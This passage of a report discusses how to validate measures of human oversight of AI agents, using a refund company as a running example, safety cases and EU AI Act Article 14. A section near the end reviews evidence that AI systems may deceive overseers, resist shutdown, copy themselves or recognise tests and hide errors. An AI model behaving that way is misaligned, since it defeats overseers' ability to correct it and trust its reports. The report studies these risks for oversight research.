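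| | Felt control, questionnaire | Oversight quality, questionnaire | Felt control, task | Oversight quality, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control, questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
| Oversight quality, questionnaire | .45 | (.80) | | |
| Felt control, task | **.50** | .15 | (.60) | |
| Oversight quality, task | .10 | **.55** | .20 | (.70) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between two methods of measuring the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske want the bold figures to be clearly above zero, higher than the correlations between measures that share neither attribute nor method (.10 and .15), and higher than those between different attributes measured by the same method (.45 and .20). They also want the attributes to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. The company would need a third attribute to check this,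 because two attributes have only one relation between them.

The company might instead find that the two questionnaires correlate at .70, while the oversight questionnaire correlates at only .15 with the task. The oversight questionnaire would then probably reflect confidence or a habit of giving high ratings. A manager who saw only the .70 correlation might conclude that operators who feel in control are better overseers.

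Real tables often look like this. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but rated courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 aspects. Only one aspect received two ratings that agreed more closely than ratings of different aspects by different people.

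Researchers later built statistical models to separate attribute from method more formally. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution, and experts disagree about which version to use. The paper proposes applying Campbell and Fiske's rules to correlations between factors instead of correlations between raw scores, which removes much of the measurement error.

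### How noise weakens a correlation

Measurement error matters here because it makes correlations smaller. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two measures have a true correlation of .60 and reliabilities of .50 and .70, their expected observed correlation is .60 × √(.50 × .70), or about .35. A company that expected .60 might wrongly conclude that the measures have little in common.

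Dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses the calculation but also magnifies the uncertainty. If the .35 came from 60 operators, its 95% confidence interval would run from about .11 to .55. After correction, the interval for the true correlation would run from about .18 to .94, even if the company knew both reliabilities exactly. The reliabilities also have to account for the right kinds of error. If operators take the two tests on different days, Cronbach's alpha will be too high because it doesn't reflect day-to-day changes, and the correction will be too small.

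Noise can also make measures look less valid than they are. If both tasks in the example were much shorter, their scores would be noisier, and the bold correlations would shrink while the .45 between the two questionnaires stayed the same. The company should therefore publish each measure's reliability next to the correlations, as Campbell and Fiske did where they had the figures.

### Rated and tested situation awareness

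Researchers in aviation and defence have spent decades comparing ratings with tests of situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is going on around them. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten things from 1 to 7 after a task, including how familiar and complex the situation was and how much mental capacity they had to spare. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the screens and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next. The score depends on how well their answers match the actual state of the simulation.

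*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, compared a freeze test (SAGAT), self-ratings (SART) and an interview during a military planning task. No two of the measures correlated significantly, and only SAGAT correlated significantly with performance. The paper also describes a 1998 study of fighter pilots by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and her colleagues, which found no correlation between SAGAT and SART. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley reported that a few studies had found moderate correlations between the two, but most had found no significant one. She argued that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

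Many of these null results are weak evidence on their own. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-analysed 38 papers on awareness and performance, which had a median of 24 participants. If noise reduced a true correlation of .60 between two measures to .35, a study of that size would find no significant correlation about three times in five.

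Noise can't explain everything, though. In a study of air traffic controllers that Salmon and colleagues summarise, controllers who did better on SAGAT's questions about what the situation meant and what would happen next rated their own understanding lower. Random error weakens a correlation but doesn't systematically reverse it. SART scores have also correlated strongly with a workload questionnaire, as expected, since several SART items are about demands on attention. So Endsley's explanation is plausible, although she developed SAGAT and has an interest in its success.

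#### Does tested awareness predict performance?

Disagreement between SART and SAGAT doesn't show that SAGAT is right. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM, which asks similar questions without freezing the task and scores how quickly people answer. She found that the two predicted performance equally well, but that SAGAT was more sensitive to differences between conditions (94% versus 64%).

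Bakdash and colleagues object to how she assessed prediction. She gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant, and she left non-significant correlations out of the average. Under the conditions typical of these papers (24 participants, three correlations and a true correlation of .29), a paper would get full marks about 80% of the time. The average correlation fell from .46 to .29 when Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from the 38 papers.

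A broader meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covers 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was .26, and the plausible range for an individual correlation ran from −.15 to .60. Knowing what is going on seems to help people perform better on average, but a company can't assume it will help in any particular job. For example, a new display that raises operators' SAGAT scores may not reduce wrong refunds.

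### Measuring agency through time perception

Because ratings are so unreliable, it is appealing to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen through one's own action, without asking about it. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and judge when each event happened. People judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either event occurred alone. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made a finger twitch involuntarily, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart instead. Many researchers have since used the perceived shortening of time between a voluntary action and its effect, called intentional binding, as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

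In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show people matching events with and without an action of their own. The perceived time between events was compressed just as much when people did nothing. The researchers argued that the simplest explanation is that people perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not they were the cause.

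Defenders of the measure can point to Haggard's involuntary twitches, which didn't produce the compression. But a twitch is unexpected and feels different from a deliberate press, so intention wasn't the only difference. Defenders can also argue that watching a lifelike virtual hand gives people some feeling of agency, so binding might still track that feeling when nobody acts. Comparing binding with people's ratings of agency in each condition would help test this. A more modest defence is that causation produces most of the effect and intention adds to it. Researchers still disagree about whether any binding remains after subtracting the amount found in a well-matched condition without action.

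The refund company would need such a condition before it used binding to claim that operators feel in control. Operators could watch the same click and confirmation message without clicking anything themselves. If the compression were as large as when they clicked, it would not be evidence of felt control, even though an indirect measure like binding is hard to fake.

### Rated and tested competence with AI

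The September 2026 review *Beyond AI Literacy* compares people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on knowledge tests. It combined three correlations:

| Participants | Correlation between ratings and test scores |
|---|---|
| 120 | .21 |
| 514 | .04 |
| 2,131 | .05 |

The pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. The review doesn't correct for measurement error, but doing so would change little. Even if the ratings and the tests both had a reliability of only .50, the correction would raise the correlation to .11 and the upper limit to .31. By contrast, the tests in the two larger studies correlated at .58 and .59 with another knowledge test.

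All three correlations come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about other questionnaires. The largest study has 77% of the weight in the analysis, and its reported p-value of .11 is inconsistent with its correlation and sample size, which imply a p-value of about .02. The review therefore gives a good reason not to use these self-ratings in place of a test, but it doesn't reliably estimate how self-rated and tested competence relate in general.

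It also describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 288 teachers rated themselves on four aspects of AI literacy and took tests of three. Teachers' ratings of their AI ethics correlated at .11 with the test of practical and ethical use, but at .23 with the test of conceptual understanding. This fails one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, that a measure correlate more strongly with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits. However, all four ratings correlated most strongly with the conceptual test, so that test may simply have been more reliable than the other two.

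None of the instruments in the review covers every skill needed to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions, recovering from a mistake and checking that it ran the tests it reported. The refund company therefore couldn't use a good AI-literacy score as evidence that somebody can oversee its agent.

### Three tests that people confuse

Papers often call a measure "validated" after it has passed one of three quite different tests:

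| Test | What researchers do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups | Compare groups that should differ, such as trainees and experienced operators | Whether the attribute, or something else about the groups, causes the difference |
| Experimental change | Randomly assign people to conditions that should change the attribute | Whether scores distinguish between people in the same condition |
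| Prediction | Collect scores first and outcomes later | Why the scores predict the outcome |

Experienced operators might score higher than trainees on an oversight questionnaire either because they oversee better or because they are more confident. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of .37 between experience and score. Even with that correlation, the questionnaire could be useless for choosing among experienced operators.

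In an experiment, the change has to affect the intended attribute without affecting others. Scores on the trust scale that Scharowski and colleagues tested differed strongly between videos of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, but the untrustworthy ones probably also alarmed people. In a study of air defence teams that Salmon and colleagues describe, SART, SAGAT and a method with real-time questions all distinguished an easy scenario from a demanding one, but SART didn't correlate significantly with the other two. A pure measure of workload would also have distinguished the two scenarios. A good experiment therefore also includes a change that shouldn't affect the score, such as making the refund operators busier without changing what their stop button can do.

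The air traffic study shows that a measure can detect a change without predicting an outcome. SAGAT scores differed between a traditional and an enhanced display, while SART and the real-time questions showed no significant difference. The total SAGAT score didn't correlate significantly with performance, although some individual SAGAT questions did.

#### A trust scale for health advice

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt at prediction. 385 people in the UK read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting at home. They then saw advice from an AI model and chose again. The first choices of 146 people differed from the AI's advice, so the researchers could see whether these people switched to it. Everyone then filled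 in the new ten-item scale and two older trust questionnaires.

| Measure | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | .35 | .20 to .49 |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale | .24 | .09 to .39 |
| General tendency to trust technology | .07 | −.10 to .23 |

Kopka and colleagues conclude that TAIGHA is more strongly associated with reliance than general trust scales are. The comparison with the general tendency to trust technology supports this. The comparison with Jian's scale is less clear, because the intervals overlap and the paper reports no test of the difference. The published correlations imply a difference of .11 (95% confidence interval about −.02 to .24), assuming the two scales correlated as strongly among these 146 people as in the whole sample.

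The design also favours TAIGHA. One of its items, "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", nearly describes the behaviour the scale is supposed to predict. Participants also completed the scale after they had decided. Someone who had just switched to the AI's advice might report trusting it to be consistent with that choice, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of behaviour on scores. Asking half the participants to complete the scale after reading the advice but before choosing again would show how much the timing affects the correlation.

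Even a correlation of .35 means that trust scores account for only about 12% of the variation in whether people switched. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring actual behaviour alongside trust whenever possible. They tested TAIGHA against a simple switch score, which is fair for a trust scale but can't show whether TAIGHA measures appropriate reliance.

Questionnaires can sometimes predict both whether people follow an AI's output and how well they judge it. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use whose scores predicted how accurately people judged claims in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. Judging claims is closer to oversight than switching to the AI's answer is, although checking a claim in a study is easier than stopping an agent while it is working.

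### What a new measure adds to accuracy

Even a measure that predicts an outcome may be unnecessary if the company already has a simpler one. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a new measure to those already in use. For oversight scores, the obvious thing to beat is accuracy, the share of ordinary cases a person judges correctly. In a linear model, the increase in the share of the outcome's variation that the measures explain is

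increase = (N − A × B)² / (1 − B²)

where N is the new measure's correlation with the outcome, A is accuracy's correlation with the outcome and B is the correlation between the two measures.

Suppose the refund company develops an oversight index that correlates at .45 with the share of real errors operators later stop. Accuracy correlates at .50 with the same outcome, so it explains 25% of the variation. If the index and accuracy correlate at .80, adding the index explains only another 0.7 percentage points. If they correlate at .30, it explains another 9.9 points, even though the index is no better a predictor on its own. In a yes-or-no task, the share of "appropriate reliance" adds nothing by definition because, as Mishra and colleagues pointed out, it is the same as accuracy.

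The same formula, applied to the published correlations, gives a more favourable result for TAIGHA. Adding TAIGHA to Jian's scale raises the explained variation in switching from about 6% to 12%, while adding Jian's scale to TAIGHA raises it by almost nothing. So TAIGHA probably carries extra information about switching, though this could be because its items overlap with the behaviour.

Measurement noise can also make an index seem to measure something new. Suppose two short accuracy tests each correlate at .40 with errors stopped and at .60 with each other. Adding the second test to the first explains another 4 percentage points of the variance in errors stopped, although both tests measure the same ability. A new index that adds 4 points may also be another noisy measure of accuracy. The company can check by comparing the gain from the index with the gain from adding accuracy cases that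 take the same amount of testing time.

*Beyond AI Literacy* makes a stricter comparison. It predicts the task performance of 83 people working with generative AI from a 20-question knowledge test and self-rated ChatGPT literacy, controlling for their initial performance. The self-ratings made no significant contribution to the prediction, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a small one.

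### Finding an outcome to check against

These tests of prediction need an outcome, or criterion, and a good one is hard to find for oversight. Serious harms are rare, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Seeded errors avoid both problems, but comparing results on one set of seeded errors with results on another can't show how well either predicts real harm.

Rare outcomes also limit how high a correlation can be. If the 5% of operators with the highest scores on a normally distributed risk measure were exactly the ones who let a serious error through that year, the score would still correlate at only .47 with having had such an incident. If 1% of operators had an incident, the limit would be .27. Luck and differences in workload will lower the correlation further, so a low correlation with serious incidents isn't proof of a bad measure.

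#### Expert panels

A company can ask experts what the operator should have done. This produces a criterion within days and works for ordinary decisions, where there is no harm to observe. Experts disagree with one another, but averaging their ratings makes the criterion more reliable. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of .40, the Spearman–Brown formula gives .77 for the average of five experts.

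Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the experts share. If all five learned the job from the same manual, they may approve the same kind of forged receipt that the operators approve. Hospital reviewers have also reached very different verdicts on overridden drug alerts, which suggests that results can depend on the panel's standards. Panels should see only what the operator could have seen, without the operator's decision or the outcome, because a decision looks worse to someone who knows it ended badly.

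#### Delayed outcomes

Some right answers become known later, when a bank reports fraud or a patient returns with the disease that a scan missed. These outcomes don't rely on a panel's opinion, but somebody has to discover the error. Suppose customers report nearly every missing £900 refund but seldom notice a wrong £9 one. An oversight measure that mainly reflects attention to large amounts would then seem to predict errors in general. A company can reduce this bias by following a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about, until it knows the right answers.

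Waiting for real outcomes also delays validation, and the agent may change before the results arrive. *Beyond AI Literacy* suggests checking samples of people's completed work after 30 and 60 days for unsupported claims, unauthorised actions and rework. That seems a reasonable compromise for work with an agent, where many faults surface within weeks.

#### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't. The most useful near misses for checking an oversight measure are errors that the overseer missed and a later safeguard caught. If a bank's final check stops 95% of the wrong refunds that operators approve, the company has 19 near misses for every wrong payment, so it can compare operators much sooner than if it counted only losses.

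But the errors the bank catches may not resemble the ones it misses. It might recognise a closed account but not a forged receipt. Self-reported near misses are even harder to interpret, since an office with conscientious staff will report more of them. And counting near misses that the overseer caught would make a good overseer look worse. The company should therefore use automatic records where it can, divide the count by the number of refunds each operator handled, and note the stage at which each error was stopped.

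#### Randomised changes to oversight

Panels, delayed outcomes and near misses do not show what would have happened with different oversight. Since oversight quality means a reduction in harm, a randomised comparison is the most direct way to measure it. The company could randomly release half of all refunds under £20 without review, send the rest to operators and compare the losses, including the cost of wrongly blocked refunds. For larger refunds, where skipping review would be too risky, it could compare two approval screens or one reviewer with two.

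Such trials work well for common errors but badly for rare ones, which take far more cases to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong payments from 2% to 1%, the company needs about 2,300 refunds in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in a serious harm from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 in each.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that randomise people's access to AI, but some of its warnings also apply here. Participants can influence each other, so if operators share tips about the new screen, the company should randomise whole teams instead of individuals. This requires a larger sample of refunds, because operators in the same team tend to perform alike. The company should also keep the same version of the agent throughout the trial.

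A trial that compares two screens can also test whether an oversight score is a good substitute for measuring harm, but only if the company records the score in both groups and checks whether the screen with the higher score also has lower losses. One trial provides only one such comparison, and the score and the losses could agree by chance. Several trials of different changes, such as new training, a slower pace or a second reviewer, would show whether a ten-point rise in the score usually comes with a similar fall in losses. If better training and a new screen raise the score equally but only the training reduces losses, the company can't use the score to choose its next screen.

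## Using a score in a safety claim or a compliance decision

A company that has validated an oversight score will usually want to cite it, for instance to convince a regulator that its AI agent is safe enough, but it needs an argument as well as a score. Companies in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

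The refund company's argument might have four steps:

1. Operators review every refund before payment.
2. Their oversight score is 95%.
3. They will therefore stop nearly all harmful errors.
4. The agent is therefore safe enough to handle refunds.

Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence needed | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records showing that every refund waits for a ruling, and review times long enough to read it | The agent issues store credit instead, which nobody reviews |
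| 2 | The number of seeded errors, the false-alarm rate, the margin of error, the date and the agent's version | The score comes from a short test of an older agent |
| 3 | Seeded errors as varied and as rare as real ones, during normal shifts, with the real stop procedure | Operators catch wrong amounts but not forged receipts |
| 4 | The harm that remains, the harm from blocking correct refunds, and a limit that somebody set in advance | The few errors that operators miss are the expensive ones |

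The last failure is easy to overlook because the score can be accurate. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 errors a year, of which 950 would cost £20 each if missed and 50 would cost £5,000 each. Operators catch 98% of the small errors and 40% of the large ones. Their hit rate is 95.1%, but the 19 small and 30 large errors they miss cost £150,380, which is 56% of what the errors would have cost if operators had caught none.

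### Two safeguards that miss the same errors

Safety claims often combine human review with an automatic safeguard. Suppose the refund company adds a filter that blocks suspicious refunds before operators see them. Tested separately on the same 1,000 errors, the filter misses 10% and the operators miss 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and claim that only 1%, or 10 errors, will get past both. But the correct formula is

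share that gets past both = filter's miss rate × operators' miss rate on errors the filter missed

The second rate can be far above 10%. Suppose 900 of the errors are ordinary and 100 involve forged receipts. The filter and the operators each miss 2% of the ordinary errors and 82% of the forgeries, so each still misses 100 errors in total. The number that gets past both is

900 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.4 + 67.2, or about 68

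That is almost seven times the claimed number. Multiplying the overall rates overstates how much protection the operators add, because most of the errors they catch are errors the filter would have caught anyway. If the company knows only the two overall rates, it can't rule out complete overlap, so it can safely claim only that no more than 10% of errors will get past both.

The filter and the operators are especially likely to miss the same errors if developers trained the filter on operators' past decisions, since it will have learned to accept what they accepted. To measure this overlap, the company should seed the test with errors that have already got past the filter. These errors should be as rare in the test as they are in the operators' queue once the filter is running.

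### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

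The article lists what overseers must be able to do. It doesn't say how to test whether they can, but the methods described in earlier sections suggest some possibilities:

| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Ask them to predict where it will fail, then make it malfunction in a simulation |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Compare how often they and unaided people make the system's mistakes |
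| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what a given output means and what they would do next |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Seed errors and record whether each override takes effect |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | Run an unannounced drill and time how long it takes to reach a safe state |

Some of these tests are stricter than the text. A recruiter can be aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI and still over-rely on it. The article also requires only that the system "enable" overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue that it had complied even if overseers did badly in a test, because it gave them everything they needed. Regulators and courts will have to decide how far to accept that defence.

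For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check helps only to the extent that the two people's judgements are independent. If both look at the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistake.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

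Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, was still a committee draft when Langer and colleagues discussed it in their 2025 paper on compliance testing. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were also working on a framework for trustworthy AI. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies can't be sure they comply. They also warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant, so after an incident a company could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

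### Checklists or tests

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has learned about over-reliance, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Auditors already use checklists, and they are cheap. But a complete one is hard to write, because the Act's requirements can be broken down into endless details, such as the maximum length of a shift. A company can also satisfy every item without reducing any risk. In Anthropic's study, every tester had a prompt and could reject the dangerous command, which would satisfy an item about the ability to intervene, but the testers rejected only 13.6% of the commands.

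Experiments test directly whether overseers detect errors and stop them. They are expensive and need people trained in empirical methods, which is hardest on small businesses. The results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the tests after changing its software or staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running experiments when a checklist gives unclear results. But a clear pass can also be wrong. Where mistakes could do serious harm, it would be safer to use the checklist first to reject arrangements that can't work, such as those without a stop button, and then test the rest. Providers could spare small businesses some of the cost by running the large studies themselves and supplying a short test for customers to repeat with their own staff.

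The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, gives more reasons to test. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about technology, people and how they work together. Several would undermine the refund company's argument:

- *The system will hand over control in unusual situations.* It may not recognise that a situation is unusual, or may have no way to hand over.
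- *Operators have the authority to decide.* They may fear the consequences of overriding an output that later proves correct.
- *Operators have the means to override.* In Poland's job centres, staff could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.
- *Explanations improve oversight.* In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.
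- *Operators want to reduce the risks.* The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which people tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

The last assumption is also a problem for detection tests. An operator who catches every seeded error in a test may let a real one through if correcting it would cost the employer money. The company could check this by seeding some refunds that are too high and others that are too low. If both kinds of error are equally easy to spot and operators catch 90% of the overpayments but only 50% of the underpayments, they are probably protecting the company better than its customers.

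### Safety cases and outside audits in late 2026

Developers have begun to use the language of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

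The automatic pause is a sensible precaution, but an acknowledged alert shows only that somebody responded. OpenAI could test whether staff understand the alerts by planting some with known causes and checking whether the person who acknowledged each one identified its cause. Vetoes are as ambiguous as overrides, because a year without a veto could mean that every safety case was sound or that nobody read them closely.

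OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This time is a useful measure of actual control, and many companies could copy it. A complete measure would start timing when the problem begins, because people may take hours to notice it.

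Outside assessors could examine such questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These restrictions matter a good deal for evidence on human oversight, because an assessor who can't interview the people who handle alerts, or read what they write to each other, will struggle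 to learn how they reach their decisions.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

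None of these laws and commitments appears to require a validated measure of human oversight. Article 14 comes closest, since it lists the abilities that overseers need. Audits may not fill the gap, because a developer can pass an audit against its own safety framework without testing overseers if the framework includes no such test. Developers also mostly publish measures of their models. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers standard tests of models, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A company could do all of this well without knowing how often its staff miss a real warning.

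### How strong is the evidence on loss of control?

Some safety claims also depend on how the AI behaves towards its overseers. An operator's hit rate of 95% means little if the agent can recognise the test or hide its errors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI hard to control, such as strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability to copy itself, and grades the quality of each study's evidence on three dimensions.

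For construct validity, the reviewers asked whether a study defined the property clearly and captured its structure, whether its results agreed with other measures of the same property, and whether it might have measured something else. Content validity concerned missing or overemphasised aspects, and external validity concerned whether the results would hold outside the experiment. Three reviewers scored each dimension separately and settled differences by majority vote. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 sets of scores:

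| Dimension | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Evidence with an "insufficient" score on any dimension counted as "speculative". If most scores were cautionary, the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the results. A "highly" plausible or implausible rating required a majority of "reasonable" scores, which only one set had.

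Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including deception. They rated the evidence on self-copying speculative because two studies of similar quality disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. Studies of situational awareness show why construct validity matters, because a model may recognise a published test from questions it memorised during training, which is different from working out that it is being tested.

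Nearly every study received the same score for content and external validity, so those two scales hardly distinguish better studies from worse ones. The reviewers scored independently, but they used AI-generated lists of possible problems, which could have led them to the same conclusions. Six of the eight properties would be graded speculative under stricter scoring, and agency and deception would be graded highly plausible under more lenient scoring. Uuk and colleagues present their rules as a transparent procedure and acknowledge that nobody has validated them.

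The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its conclusion about situational awareness is weak evidence about current models. OpenAI now discusses models' awareness of being evaluated as an issue for the external validity of its own tests.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean "unlikely". A company therefore can't cite the review's weak evidence of danger to show that its agent won't deceive overseers. It would need good evidence that the agent doesn't. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so some of this evidence may never become strong.

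### When a score becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, England's health service required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that recorded times bunched just below eight minutes, and that inspectors had found about a third of ambulance services "corrected" some of their times. Reported performance had risen sharply, but nobody could tell how much of the rise was real. Critics describe the same problem with disengagement reports, which they say pushed self-driving car companies towards easy roads.

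Override quotas would probably distort oversight in a similar way. Suppose an auditor suspects that the refund operators approve everything, and the company responds by requiring each of them to override at least 5% of refunds. The agent gets 10 of every 1,000 refunds wrong. A good operator catches 8 of these and wrongly blocks 5 correct refunds, for an override rate of 1.3%. To meet the quota, she has to reject another 37. If she picks them at random from the 987 she would have approved, of which only 2 are wrong, she will catch about one more error per 13,000 refunds. She will also block about 42 correct refunds per 1,000 instead of 5.

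Targets for speed can be just as harmful. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more. Many processed notices without proper review, so the number a person approved would have provided almost no evidence of oversight.

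The refund company can reduce this pressure by keeping scores for safety claims separate from those for pay and promotion. It should also track a measure harder to influence, such as losses that the bank reports, and be suspicious if the oversight score rises while those losses don't fall.

### Blame and false reassurance

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't perform the oversight required, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the institutions that adopt the algorithms to the staff who use them.

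After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. They also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

An oversight score can make an operator look more to blame for a missed error than she is. An operator with a certified hit rate of 95% still misses one error in twenty when she performs exactly as certified. If one of those misses is a disastrous refund, her employer might say that the system was safe and she was careless. But a single miss is not evidence of negligence, and the employer decided that one in twenty was acceptable. If 1,000 errors reach a team of such operators each year, the company should expect about 50 misses and be ready to answer for them.

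An inflated oversight score can also lead a company to choose a worse AI system. Suppose it can use either an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong and runs without review, or a cheaper one that gets 5% wrong before operators review its decisions. If operators stop 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of the cheaper agent's refunds are still wrong after review, so it is the better choice. If they stop only 60%, 2% are still wrong, twice the other agent's rate. The EDPS gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as a real example of relying on human review in this way. The system sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

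### Is an imperfect number better than none?

Managers often reply that they have to make decisions and would rely on impressions without a score. Impressions can be biased too, and they are harder to check. A rough score repeated every month can reveal a decline that nobody would otherwise have noticed. If companies had to wait for complete validation, many would measure nothing, because their agents change faster than researchers can finish their studies.

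Whether a company can rely on a flawed score depends on how the score is likely to be wrong and what the company does with it. Suppose a company tests how many errors its operators catch, but the operators know they are being tested and the errors are easier than real ones. Both flaws raise the share they catch. If operators still catch only 40%, the company has good reason to add safeguards, since they probably do worse at work. If they catch 95%, the company has learned much less, and the score doesn't justify release because the flaws may have inflated it.

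The case for using a new score is weakest when a company uses it to remove an existing safeguard. If the company drops a second reviewer because the first has a high score, it replaces a known protection with an untested inference. Having no score may well be better than having a poor one in that case, because without it the company would probably have kept the second reviewer.

### How much evidence each use needs

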